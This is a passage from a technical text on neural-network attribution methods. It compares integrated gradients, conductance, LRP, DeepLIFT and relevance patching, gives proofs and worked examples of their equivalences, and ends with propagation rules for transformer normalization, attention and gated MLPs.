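The scores of 0 and 0 in the table are exactly the effects of ablating each unit alone. This holds in general. Let $n(x)$ be the activation of unit $n$ on the actual input, $n(x')$ its activation on the baseline or any other input, and $\Delta n=n(x)-n(x')$. Write $\varphi(v)=F(x\mid n\leftarrow v)$ for the output when a researcher sets the unit to $v$, leaves the rest of its layer alone and lets the later layers respond. The path integral for this unit is

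$$\Delta n\int_0^1\varphi'\big(n(x')+t\,\Delta n\big)\,dt=\varphi(n(x))-\varphi(n(x')).$$

The first term on the right is the original output, $F(x)$, and the second is the output after activation patching. Their difference is $-I(n)$, the patching effect with its sign reversed. This requires only that the output is continuous, with at most isolated kinks, as the unit's activation changes.

If the other units stay at their baseline activations instead, the same proof shows that a unit's score equals the effect of restoring that unit. In the small network, both scores are then 1. Neither version is complete, because each unit's score comes from a different path.

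Integrating gradients separately for each unit gives an exact score in theory, but it saves no computation, because activation patching finds the same number with one forward pass per unit. Estimating the integral takes many forward and backward passes per unit, and the result is still only approximate. Integrated gradients saves computation only if many units can share the same passes.

This matters for one of the best-known uses of the method in language models. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) looked for the features behind particular behaviours of Pythia-70M, a small language model. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, identified by a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder. Features can be scored in the same way as neurons. The paper's formula averages the gradient at ten points between a feature's activations on two prompts,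 then multiplies that average by the difference between the two activations. The formula is written for a single feature, so read literally, it changes one feature at a time and would approach the exact patching effect with enough steps.

Marks and colleagues' description of the computation required suggests a different procedure. They say that any number of features can be scored in parallel if none depends on another, and that the extra computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network, but not with the number of features. This implies that all the features in a layer move together in the same passes. Only different layers need separate passes, since moving an earlier layer would also change the later ones.

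The method therefore appears to use the straight joint path in activation space. In the small network, its scores would converge to ⅔ and ⅓ as the number of steps increases, although the individual patching effects are both 0. In the limit, the sum of the scores does equal the effect of patching the whole layer at once (again with the sign reversed).

Arora and colleagues also write the formula for a single unit, but their experiments use the same code, so the same probably applies to their scores. They call conductance "arguably the most principled" way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, and regret that recent benchmarks don't use it. Results for "integrated gradients" on a language model's neurons therefore usually come from a different path than the one conductance uses.

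### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms. They claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy four of them:

- Scores depend only on the function that the network computes.
- The scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Scores are complete.
- A variable that never affects the function scores 0.

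Lundstrom and colleagues show that this claim doesn't hold as it stands. The claim relies on a cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that higher demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. The theorem concerns averages over monotone paths, on which no variable reverses direction. But a neural network's output can fall, so negative scores have to be allowed, and allowing them also admits paths that are not monotone.

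The counterexample is the product $x_1x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The path raises $x_2$ to 1, raises $x_1$ to 1, and then lowers $x_2$ back to 0. Raising $x_1$ while $x_2$ is 1 contributes 1, and lowering $x_2$ while $x_1$ is 1 contributes −1, so the scores are (1, −1). These scores satisfy all four axioms. On a monotone path, $x_2$ would stay at 0 and both scores would be 0.

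Lundstrom and colleagues correct the claim by adding a fifth axiom, which forbids negative scores if the output never falls as the variables move from the baseline towards their actual values. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, the zero-score axiom and this new one are exactly the averages over monotone paths. They extend one direction of the result to ReLU networks, provided that the paths don't run along kinks. Without the fifth axiom, it is not known whether every method that satisfies the other four is at least an average over paths of some kind.

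For hidden units, the fifth axiom causes trouble. As Lundstrom and colleagues note, the path that conductance follows through a hidden layer may not be monotone, because a unit can rise and then fall while the input moves steadily. To see the effect, add a second layer to the small network and change its output:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1),\qquad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-2h_2),\qquad G=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

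As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $a$ rises from 0 to 2, while $b$ rises to 1 and returns to 0. The output starts to respond at $x=\tfrac12$, when $b$ is already $\tfrac12$. From then on, $b$ rises another $\tfrac12$ and then falls by 1, so its conductance is $-\tfrac12$. The conductance of $a$ is $1\tfrac12$, and the total of 1 is correct. But $b$ is 0 on both the baseline and the actual input, and raising it can never lower the output. Its negative score violates the fifth axiom, applied to this layer. DeepLIFT and ablation would both give $b$ a score of 0.

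These theorems cover methods whose scores depend only on the function and its two endpoints, but conductance also depends on the path the hidden activations take between those endpoints. Suppose that $h_2$ in the original small network were $\mathrm{ReLU}(x/2)$. It would have the same activations as before at $x=0$ and $x=2$, and the rest of the network would be unchanged. But the activations of the two units would now rise together in a straight line, and their conductances would be ⅔ and ⅓ instead of 1 and 0.

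The straight path in activation space avoids both problems, since it is ordinary integrated gradients with the hidden layer as the input. But its scores no longer split each input's integrated gradient into the parts that flow through each unit. The axioms don't determine which of these properties matters more for a hidden unit. Dhamdhere and colleagues claim only that their definition is mathematically natural, not that it is the unique best one. Leino and colleagues do prove a uniqueness theorem for hidden units, but it is for internal influence. One of their axioms requires a variable's score in a linear model to be its coefficient, while conductance would multiply the coefficient by the variable's change from the baseline.

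## Which propagation rules are gradients with altered slopes

At $x=2$ in the small network, gradient times activation and LRP both gave $h_1$ and $h_2$ scores of 0, while DeepLIFT gave them ⅔ and ⅓. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP's ε-rule and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule are both ordinary backpropagation with altered slopes at the nonlinearities. This explains the agreement and the disagreement, because two methods give the same scores if they use the same slopes and baseline.

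### The proofs

Take the recursion that backpropagation uses and replace the derivative $f'$ with some other function $g$:

$$c_i=\sum_j w_{ji}\,g(z_j)\,c_j.$$

The coefficient $c$ starts at 1 for the output $F$. If $g=f'$, then $c_i$ is the derivative of $F$ with respect to $a_i$. The weights stay the same whatever $g$ is. The network may contain only weighted sums and nonlinearities with a single input, so it never multiplies one activation by another.

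For LRP, the claim is that every unit's score under the ε-rule, as ε goes to 0, is

$$R_i=a_i\,c_i\qquad\text{with}\qquad g(z)=\frac{f(z)}{z}.$$

The proof works down from the output by induction. LRP gives the output a score equal to its value, and the output's coefficient is 1, so the formula holds there. Now suppose it holds for every unit $j$ in some layer, so that $R_j=a_jc_j=f(z_j)\,c_j$. Putting this into the propagation rule gives the scores in the layer below:

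$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ji}}{z_j}\,f(z_j)\,c_j=a_i\sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\,c_j=a_ic_i.$$

The formula therefore holds for every layer. An output without a nonlinearity counts as $f(z)=z$, with a slope of 1. The proof requires every $z_j$ to be nonzero and to include the bias. Ancona and colleagues state the result for input features, but the induction passes through all the hidden layers, so it also covers hidden units.

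The proof for DeepLIFT has the same form. Its backward pass starts with the change in output, $\Delta F$, and divides each unit's score in proportion to the changes that its inputs contribute. If $s_j=\Delta a_j\,c_j$ in one layer, then in the layer below

$$s_i=\sum_j\frac{w_{ji}\,\Delta a_i}{\Delta z_j}\,\Delta a_j\,c_j=\Delta a_i\sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{\Delta a_j}{\Delta z_j}\,c_j=\Delta a_i\,c_i.$$

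The slope is now $\Delta a_j/\Delta z_j$, or $(f(z)-f(z^0))/(z-z^0)$, where $z^0$ is the reference pre-activation. Counting the bias makes no difference here, since it cancels in $\Delta z_j$.

With either slope, a unit's score is the same before and after its nonlinearity. For LRP, $z\cdot f(z)/z=f(z)$, and for DeepLIFT, $\Delta z\cdot\Delta a/\Delta z=\Delta a$. The derivative doesn't generally have this property. In the earlier GELU example, gradient times activation gives scores of opposite signs before and after the nonlinearity, while LRP gives −0.159 in both places.

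If ε is not negligible, LRP is still a backward pass with an altered slope, $f(z)/(z+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z))$. For an active ReLU with $z=1$ and ε = 1, the slope is ½ instead of 1.

The result also makes both methods easy to program. Ancona and colleagues replace the gradient of each nonlinearity in TensorFlow with a function of a few lines. Their printed code adds ε without matching the sign of $z$, so it can divide by 0 when $z$ is slightly negative. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) instead rewrites the forward pass without changing its output, so that ordinary gradients multiplied by activations give LRP scores at any hidden layer. For one variant of LRP, this was about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an existing toolbox on two language models.

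### LRP in ReLU networks

For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative, just like the derivative. LRP's 0-rule therefore equals gradient times activation if every later nonlinearity is a ReLU. The equality also holds with max-pooling, because both methods pass everything to the unit with the largest activation.

Shrikumar and colleagues showed this in 2016 by following a score through two layers and noticing that the activation in between cancels. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues proved it by induction the same year in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, treating each bias as an extra input with a constant activation of 1. Leaving a bias out of the rule's denominator changes the slope. For example, if a ReLU has a bias of 2 and its inputs contribute 1, its activation is 3, and the slope without the bias in the denominator is 3/1 = 3 instead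 of 1.

The score that a bias absorbs also has a counterpart in terms of gradients. Unit $j$ has a score of $f(z_j)\,c_j$ and its bias takes the fraction $b_j/z_j$. In a ReLU network this comes to

$$\frac{b_j}{z_j}\,f(z_j)\,c_j=b_j\,f'(z_j)\,c_j=b_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial b_j}.$$

LRP's conservation property, with the biases included, is therefore the version of Euler's theorem that we used for gradient times activation.

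The equality also makes the 0-rule's instability look less serious. In the earlier example, contributions of 3 and −2.99 turned a score of 1 into scores of 300 and −299. But a ReLU with these contributions has an activation of 0.01. If LRP has used the 0-rule all the way from the output, the unit's score is $0.01\,c_j$ and its inputs receive $3c_j$ and $-2.99c_j$. An input can therefore receive 300 only if the output's sensitivity to the unit, $c_j$, is 100. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that computing gradient times input directly avoids the division, so it needs no ε.

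LRP therefore fails to account for saturation, just as gradient times activation does, so their agreement at $x=2$ is not evidence that $h_1$ and $h_2$ don't matter.

Kindermans and colleagues argue from the equality that the 0-rule implicitly assumes there is no noise, though they accept that it correctly decomposes what the network computes for a given input. Suppose one unit has an activation of 6, with a signal of 1 and noise of 5, and another has an activation of 5, all of it the same noise. A later unit subtracts the second activation from the first and recovers the signal. The 0-rule gives the two units scores in the ratio 6 to −5, although the second carries no information about the signal.

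This is a mistake if the scores are meant to identify evidence for the prediction, which the second unit isn't, but not if they are meant to reflect the effect of removing a unit, since removing this one would let the noise through. Kindermans and colleagues suggest that the rule is more reliable in higher layers, where earlier work had found less noise, but their own experiment, on handwritten digits, tested only scores for inputs.

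### When LRP equals DeepLIFT

LRP's slope, $f(z)/z$, is DeepLIFT's slope with $z^0=0$ and $f(z^0)=0$. According to Ancona and colleagues, this holds for every unit when the reference input is zero, the network has no biases, and every nonlinearity satisfies $f(0)=0$, as ReLU and tanh do. Every pre-activation and activation is then 0 at the reference input, so each unit's difference from reference equals its activation, and the two methods give identical scores. Scores for hidden units also match if the scored layer's reference activations are 0 and the later layers have no biases and satisfy $f(0)=0$.

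The small network breaks the condition on biases. The last ReLU, $u=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-h_1-h_2)$, has a bias of 1, so its reference pre-activation is 1. At $x=2$ its pre-activation is −2, and the slopes are

$$\text{LRP: }\frac{0}{-2}=0,\qquad\text{DeepLIFT: }\frac{0-1}{-2-1}=\frac13.$$

This accounts for the whole difference between scores of (0, 0) and (⅔, ⅓). The bias of −1 in $h_2$ doesn't contribute, because $h_2$ is still 0 on the reference input. The bias in $F=1-u$ doesn't contribute either, because no nonlinearity follows it. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, at $x=0.25$, $u$ is on for both the reference and the actual input, both slopes are 1, and both methods give $h_1$ a score of 0.25.

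Ancona and colleagues note that LRP implicitly uses a baseline of zero. More precisely, its slope compares each pre-activation with 0, whereas DeepLIFT compares it with the value produced by running the reference input through the network. If the network has biases, there may be no input that makes every pre-activation 0. In the small network, $u$ has a pre-activation of 0 only if $h_1+h_2=1$, but LRP also compares $h_1$ and $h_2$ with 0, which would make their sum 0.

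In a ReLU network without biases, conductance with a zero baseline also equals gradient times activation. As the input scales up from zero, every hidden activation grows in proportion and no ReLU switches on or off, so the gradient stays constant along the path. Its average therefore equals its final value, and all four methods give the same scores.

However, all four methods can be misleading at once. The earlier network for $\min(a,b)$ has no biases, so at $a=3$ and $b=1$ they all give scores of 0 and 1, even though the output requires both units. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function with inputs of 1 and 3, where integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input and Shapley values give each input half. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

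### How far the slopes can diverge

With other nonlinearities, the three slopes separate. The DeepLIFT column below uses a reference pre-activation of 0:

| Nonlinearity | $z$ | Derivative | LRP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tanh | 2 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GELU | −1 | −0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.25 | 50.25 | 0.25 |
| sigmoid | −0.01 | 0.25 | −49.75 | 0.25 |
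| softplus | 0.01 | 0.50 | 69.8 | 0.50 |

The tanh unit at $z=2$ is nearly saturated. Its derivative of 0.07 is the slope at that point, where the curve is almost flat, while the ratio of 0.48 is the average slope from 0 to 2. LRP's coefficient is almost seven times as large as the gradient's, and about 46 times as large along a path through two such units.

For the sigmoid, LRP's ratio isn't an average slope. At $z=0.01$, the sigmoid is about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50, though the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Moving $z$ to −0.01 changes the ratio to about −50, even though the activation hardly changes. DeepLIFT avoids this by first subtracting the activation at the reference. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, is a smooth version of ReLU and has the same problem near 0, where its value is about 0.69.

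Ancona and colleagues tested this on networks that classified handwritten digits. With sigmoid or softplus nonlinearities, the ε-rule concentrated its scores on a few inputs and failed to give meaningful results, although the networks were at least about 98% accurate. They suspect the exploding ratio is the cause. The table supports this, since only ε limits the ratio when $f(0)\neq0$. If $f(0)=0$, the ratio stays finite and approaches $f'(0)$ as $z$ approaches 0.

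### Why average slopes only approximate integrated gradients

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both average slopes between a reference input and the actual input. DeepLIFT averages each slope on a path through the network separately and then multiplies the averages, while integrated gradients multiplies the slopes first and then averages the product.

Along a single chain of units this makes no difference. If $x$ affects $y$, and $y$ alone affects $q$, then

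$$\frac{\Delta q}{\Delta y}\cdot\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}=\frac{\Delta q}{\Delta x}.$$

The intermediate change cancels, however curved the functions are, so the two sides are equal whenever $y$ changes. The chain rule for such ratios fails only if there are several intermediate variables. Sundararajan and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write this formula with a "not equal" sign to show that the chain rule fails.

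In the small network, the branches through $h_1$ and $h_2$ rejoin at $u$. In the conductance calculation, the output's average slope was ½ over the movement of $h_1$ and 0 over that of $h_2$. The Rescale rule uses a single slope for everything that enters $u$. This slope is ⅓, the average of ½ and 0 weighted by how far each unit moves:

$$\frac{2\cdot\tfrac12+1\cdot0}{2+1}=\frac13.$$

The total is therefore correct, but the rule divides it into ⅔ and ⅓, whereas conductance gives 1 and 0. The error disappears at the input because both branches start from the same $x$, so DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both give $x$ a score of 1. If the branches had separate inputs, both equal to 2, DeepLIFT would score the inputs ⅔ and ⅓, while integrated gradients would score them 1 and 0.

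In experiments on image and text classifiers, Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients well in most cases, especially in simple networks. But they scored inputs, and errors in dividing the score among hidden units can cancel out at the inputs. This agreement is therefore weak evidence that DeepLIFT's scores for hidden units agree with conductance.

### Integrated gradients, one layer at a time

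*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) includes a theorem that a single step of the Rescale rule is integrated gradients applied to a single layer.

To prove this, treat the activations feeding unit $j$ as the inputs and $a_j$ as the output. Move all the inputs in a straight line from their reference activations to their actual ones. The pre-activation then moves steadily from $z_j^0$ to $z_j$, and the score of input $i$ is

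$$\Delta a_i\int_0^1 w_{ji}\,f'(z_j^0+t\,\Delta z_j)\,dt=\frac{w_{ji}\,\Delta a_i}{\Delta z_j}\,\big(f(z_j)-f(z_j^0)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the share that the Rescale rule gives to input $i$. The integral is exact because the unit depends on its inputs only through one weighted sum.

DeepLIFT therefore uses a new straight line at every layer, while conductance follows the activations produced by one straight line at the input. This is why the Rescale rule gave the same ⅔ and ⅓ as the straight path in activation space. The Rescale rule and that path agree exactly if there is only one nonlinear layer between the scored layer and a linear output, because the score is then a weighted sum of single steps.

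With more nonlinear layers, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule can differ. The nested version of the small network, $F=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(1-h_1)-h_2)$, has two such layers. Integrated gradients on the hidden layer still gives ⅔ and ⅓, since $F$ is the same function of $h_1$ and $h_2$, but the Rescale rule gives ½ and ½. Its step through the outer ReLU treats the inner ReLU's output as falling steadily from 1 to 0. If $h_1$ rises steadily, that output reaches 0 halfway along and stays there.

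### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues object to this kind of dependence on how a network is written. The first of their four axioms listed earlier, implementation invariance, requires identical scores for any two networks with the same output on every input. They argue that a definition of credit for inputs makes no reference to what happens inside the network. They add that if several sets of weights produce the same function, training may end at any of them, depending on something as unimportant as the starting point. Ordinary gradients satisfy the axiom, but Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP and DeepLIFT don't. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats this claim.

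In ReLU networks, LRP's 0-rule with biases in the denominator equals gradient times input. Wherever the gradient exists, the rule therefore satisfies implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. With other nonlinearities, LRP can violate the axiom badly. For example, a network that computes the sigmoid of its input returns 0.5025 at 0.01, and LRP assigns all 0.5025 to the input. When the same function is written as $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(x/2)$, LRP assigns 0.0025 to the input and 0.5 to the bias.

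It is less clear what the axiom should require for hidden units. Two networks with the same inputs and outputs may have different hidden units, so there may be no scores to compare. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* warns that without the axiom, scores may carry information about the architecture. Someone who wants to know which hidden units matter is partly looking for that information. Suppose a researcher replaces $h_1$ in the small network with two copies of itself, each with half the outgoing weight. At $x=0.25$, gradient times activation gives each copy 0.125, half of what $h_1$ had. This is the right score, because ablating one copy has half the effect that ablating $h_1$ had.

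A narrower version of the axiom does make sense. It requires the scores to stay the same when the scored units are unchanged and only the later layers are rewritten, without changing what those layers compute. Conductance and gradient times activation meet this requirement. DeepLIFT does not, because it scores $h_1$ and $h_2$ differently in the original and nested networks, even though they are the same units in both.

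Any change to $h_1$ and $h_2$ that keeps them non-negative has the same effect on the output of both networks. If the scores are meant to measure how these two units affect the output, (⅔, ⅓) and (½, ½) can't both be right, so DeepLIFT can't be defended on the grounds that the nested network processes $h_1$ in two stages instead of one. The objection therefore still applies to hidden units, but only to the part of the network that comes after them.

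### Rules that use two slopes or change the weights

The γ-rule, the αβ-rule and RevealCancel don't fit the recursion at the start, because they treat positive and negative contributions to the same unit differently. Consider an active ReLU with no bias and contributions of +3 and −1, so its activation is 2. Let its coefficient be 1 and its reference pre-activation be 0. Dividing each score by the contribution it belongs to shows the slope that each rule effectively applies:

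| Rule | Slope for +3 | Slope for −1 | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule or Rescale | 1 | 1 | 3, −1 |
| γ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.4, −0.4 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 2, 0 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 4, −2 |
| RevealCancel | 0.83 | 0.5 | 2.5, −0.5 |

All five pairs of scores sum to 2. The ReLU itself has only one derivative here, which is 1 for both inputs.

Deng and colleagues describe the rules in the last three rows with a single formula. Each rule divides the unit's change in activation $\Delta a$ into a part $\Delta a^+$ for the positive contributions and a part $\Delta a^-$ for the negative ones. The slopes are $\Delta a^+/\Delta z^+$ and $\Delta a^-/\Delta z^-$. RevealCancel finds the two parts by averaging over both orders, as described earlier. The αβ-rule fixes them at $\alpha\,\Delta a$ and $-\beta\,\Delta a$, regardless of the nonlinearity.

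One can instead read the γ-rule as a change to the weights. When the lower activations are non-negative, the rule keeps the original weights in the forward pass but replaces each weight $w$ with $w+\gamma w^+$ in the backward pass, where $w^+$ is $w$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It then applies a single slope, $f(z)$ divided by the pre-activation that the new weights produce. In the example, the +3 becomes +6, the total becomes 5 and the slope is 2/5. The scores are $6\times0.4=2.4$ and $-1\times0.4=-0.4$, as in the table.

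Deng and colleagues reject the αβ-rule, including the case α = 1 and β = 0, because it credits positive inputs with effects that belong to negative ones. Their objection is strongest for linear models. Ancona and colleagues prove that in a linear model, ablation, gradient times input, the ε-rule with negligible ε, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all agree if the baseline is zero. If the example were a plain sum of +3 and −1, these methods would give scores of 3 and −1. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 would still give 4 and −2, though removing the second input would change the sum by only 1. RevealCancel would also give 3 and −1, because the order in which positive and negative inputs are added doesn't affect their contributions to a plain sum.

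Ancona and colleagues add that they don't claim gradient-based methods are superior in general, and that backward methods with no interpretation as a gradient can have other desirable properties. Still, the justification for using the gradient is that it predicts the effect of a small change, and this doesn't apply when someone ranks hidden units with one of these other rules.

### When the equivalence says something

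It is tempting to say that all these methods are modified gradients multiplied by activations. In one sense this is true of any method. If a unit's activation isn't 0, one can write any score $s_i$ as

$$s_i=a_i\cdot\frac{s_i}{a_i}$$

and call the fraction a modified gradient. Proportional rules such as the αβ-rule even give this coefficient a recursion, because every share contains a factor of $a_i$. But the formula alone tells us nothing about the score that we didn't already know.

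The results for the 0-rule and the Rescale rule are much more informative, because they make it possible to predict how scores will behave before computing them. Both rules use the network's own weights, and each slope depends only on one nonlinearity, its pre-activation and, for DeepLIFT, the reference. For example, $f(z)/z$ alone is enough to predict that LRP will pass no relevance through inactive ReLUs, differ from the gradient for tanh, and become unstable for a sigmoid whose pre-activation is near 0. RevealCancel and the αβ-rule allow fewer such predictions, since their slopes also depend on how a unit's contributions divide into positive and negative ones.

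The table below gives the slope for each rule, where $z^\gamma$ is the pre-activation computed with the γ-rule's altered weights. The conditions apply to the layers after the scored one, except where the whole network is specified.

| Rule | Slope | Baseline | Exact equivalences and their conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | $f'(z)$ | Activation of 0 | LRP's 0-rule, if all nonlinearities are ReLUs or max-pooling and the denominators include the biases |
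| LRP, 0-rule | $f(z)/z$ | Pre-activation of 0 at each unit, if $f(0)=0$ | DeepLIFT Rescale, if the layer's reference activations are 0, there are no biases and $f(0)=0$ |
| LRP, ε-rule | $f(z)/(z+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z))$ | As for the 0-rule | The 0-rule, as ε goes to 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | $(f(z)-f(z^0))/(z-z^0)$ | Reference input | Integrated gradients on the hidden layer along a straight line, if one nonlinear layer and a linear output follow |
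| Neuron conductance | $f'(z)$ at every point on the path | Baseline input | All of the above except the ε-rule with ε > 0, if the whole network has only ReLUs and no biases, and the baseline is zero |
| LRP, γ-rule | $f(z)/z^\gamma$, with altered weights | None explicit | The 0-rule, if γ = 0 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | $\alpha f(z)/z^+$ and $-\beta f(z)/z^-$ | None explicit | The 0-rule, if α = 1, β = 0 and no contribution or bias is negative |
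| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | $\Delta a^+/\Delta z^+$ and $\Delta a^-/\Delta z^-$ | Reference input | Rescale, if all the contributions to each unit's change have the same sign |

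## Propagation rules for transformer components

The equivalences so far assume that a network only adds up weighted activations and applies each nonlinearity to one number at a time. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply and divide activations by one another. They do this in three places:

- Normalization divides the residual stream by its own size before a layer reads it.
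- Attention takes a value vector from each token and multiplies it by an attention weight. Both depend on the input.
- A gated MLP layer, as in Llama 3, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, computes each neuron's activation as a product of two numbers that both come from the layer's input.

Euler's theorem implies that if scaling a component's inputs by $c$ scales its output by $c^k$, the inputs' gradient-times-activation scores sum to $k$ times the output's score. For a ReLU layer without biases, $k$ is 1, so the scores sum to the output's score, as completeness requires. For normalization, $k$ is 0, so they sum to 0. For a product of two activations, $k$ is 2, so they sum to twice the output's score. Attention has no fixed $k$, because scaling its inputs also changes the attention weights.

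*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) identified attention heads and LayerNorm as the main reasons gradients give unreliable explanations of transformers. To address this, the proposed method freezes parts of the forward computation before the backward pass.

### Four rules

A frozen part takes its usual value in the forward pass, so the model's output doesn't change. In the backward pass it counts as a fixed number with a derivative of 0. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list four rules that work this way. Square brackets mark the frozen part:

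| Component | Forward pass | With the frozen part | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | $\dfrac{x_i-\bar x}{\sqrt{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}}$ | $\dfrac{x_i-\bar x}{\big[\sqrt{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}\big]}$ | LN-rule |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk}\,v_k$ | $\sum_k [A_{qk}]\,v_k$ | AH-rule |
| GELU or SiLU | $z\,g(z)$ | $z\,[g(z)]$ | Identity rule |
| Product | $p\,q$ | $\tfrac12\,p\,q+\tfrac12\,[p\,q]$ | Half rule |

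Here $A_{qk}$ is the weight with which token $q$ attends to token $k$, and $v_k$ is the value vector of token $k$. The function $g$ is the gate of the nonlinearity, whose value between 0 and 1 determines how much of $z$ passes through.

With its scale frozen, LayerNorm only subtracts a mean and multiplies by constants, and attention with frozen weights only adds up weighted value vectors. Both are then weighted sums, though their weights change from one input to the next.

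### Freezing the normalization scale

We again simplify normalization to $v\mapsto v/|v|$. Suppose one unit writes a 3 into the first coordinate of the residual stream and another writes a 4 into the second, so $v=(3,4)$ and $|v|=5$. The output is the first coordinate after normalization, $3/5=0.6$.

| | Unit that wrote 3 | Unit that wrote 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when set to 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
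| Gradient times activation | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Scale frozen | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Freezing the scale makes the scores complete and gives the first unit a score exactly equal to its ablation effect. But the second unit scores 0, although removing it would raise the output from 0.6 to 1. This unit lowers the output only by making the vector longer, and freezing the scale leaves that effect out of the scores. The ordinary gradient gives the second unit nearly the right score but underestimates the first unit's effect.

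The rule can also overrate a unit that writes in the direction the residual stream already points. Kramár and colleagues described this trade-off for attribution patching.

### Freezing the gate of GELU

GELU is $f(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Its derivative has two terms:

$$f'(z)=\Phi(z)+z\,\Phi'(z).$$

Freezing $\Phi(z)$ removes the second term and leaves

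$$\Phi(z)=\frac{f(z)}{z},$$

which is the slope that LRP's 0-rule applies to any nonlinearity. SiLU works the same way with the sigmoid $\sigma(z)$ as its gate. The name "identity rule" comes from the fact, shown earlier, that this slope gives a unit the same score before and after the nonlinearity.

The ratio can't grow without bound here as it did for the sigmoid, because both gates stay between 0 and 1. But it can give the wrong sign for the effect of a small change in $z$. In the earlier GELU example at $z=-1$, the derivative is −0.083 and the frozen slope is 0.159.

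### Dividing a product

If the output is the product of two activations, $p=2$ and $q=3$, its derivative is 3 with respect to $p$ and 2 with respect to $q$, so gradient times activation gives each activation a score of 6. The half rule halves both derivatives, which reduces each score to 3. Freezing $q$ instead gives $p$ the full score of 6.

| Rule | Score of $p$ | Score of $q$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
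| Gradient times activation | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half rule | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| $q$ frozen | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Setting either factor to 0 would remove the whole output, so the ordinary gradient predicts the effect of each single ablation exactly. But its scores don't sum to the output, for the same reason that the effects of restoring $h_1$ and $h_2$ one at a time summed to 2 in the small network. The half rule gives the Shapley values for a baseline of zero, and it matches the product rule in the 2016 version of DeepLIFT when both reference activations are 0.

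The half rule and freezing one factor satisfy completeness equally well. Both come from work on LRP for recurrent networks. Arras and colleagues call freezing one factor "signal-take-all" because it treats one factor as a signal and the other as a gate that lets the signal through. The AH-rule applies the same idea to attention, with the attention weight as the gate.

In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation is $h=\mathrm{SiLU}(r)\cdot u$, where $r$ and $u$ are two weighted sums of the layer's input. Freezing the sigmoid inside SiLU leaves $[\sigma(r)]\,r\,u$, which still contains the product of $r$ and $u$. Arora and colleagues point out that this product is homogeneous of degree 2, so without the half rule the score doubles each time a path passes through a gated MLP. After ten such layers, the score would be 1,024 times too large.

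The half rule can therefore change which neurons score highest. A neuron can affect the output directly through the residual stream, or through later MLP layers. The rule leaves the direct contribution unchanged but divides the contribution of a route through three gated MLPs by 8. The neuron's own product doesn't halve its score, because the backward pass reaches $h$ before that product.

Freezing all of $\mathrm{SiLU}(r)$ and assigning all the relevance to $u$ would also be complete, but a unit in an earlier layer that matters only because it opens the gate would then score 0.

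### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, applies these rules to attribution patching. LRP's score for a unit can be written as $R_n=n(x)\,\rho_n$, where Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call $\rho_n$ the propagation coefficient. RelP puts this coefficient where attribution patching has the gradient:

$$\hat I_{\text{RelP}}(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)\,\rho_n.$$

It takes no more passes than attribution patching.

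Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time and kept the name RelP. They instead describe it as an ordinary gradient computed on a replacement model, which is the original model with the frozen parts in place. The replacement model therefore has the same forward pass as the original but a different backward pass. They write the difference as $n(x)-n(x')$, which only reverses the sign.

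The two descriptions agree if the linear layers use the 0-rule. The coefficient then passes through linear layers exactly as a gradient does, by the earlier proof for that rule. Frozen normalization and frozen attention are weighted sums, so they count as linear layers. A GELU or SiLU multiplies the coefficient by $f(z)/z$, and a product multiplies it by half the other factor. In each case, the multiplier is the derivative of the component's partly frozen version, so $\rho_n$ is the gradient on the replacement model, and RelP is attribution patching on that model.

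Arras and colleagues prove this rule by rule in the opposite direction, starting from gradient times activation and arriving at LRP. They also show that the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 fits the scheme. With $z^+$ for the sum of the positive contributions, including a positive bias, one writes the pre-activation as

$$z=z^+\left[\frac{z}{z^+}\right].$$

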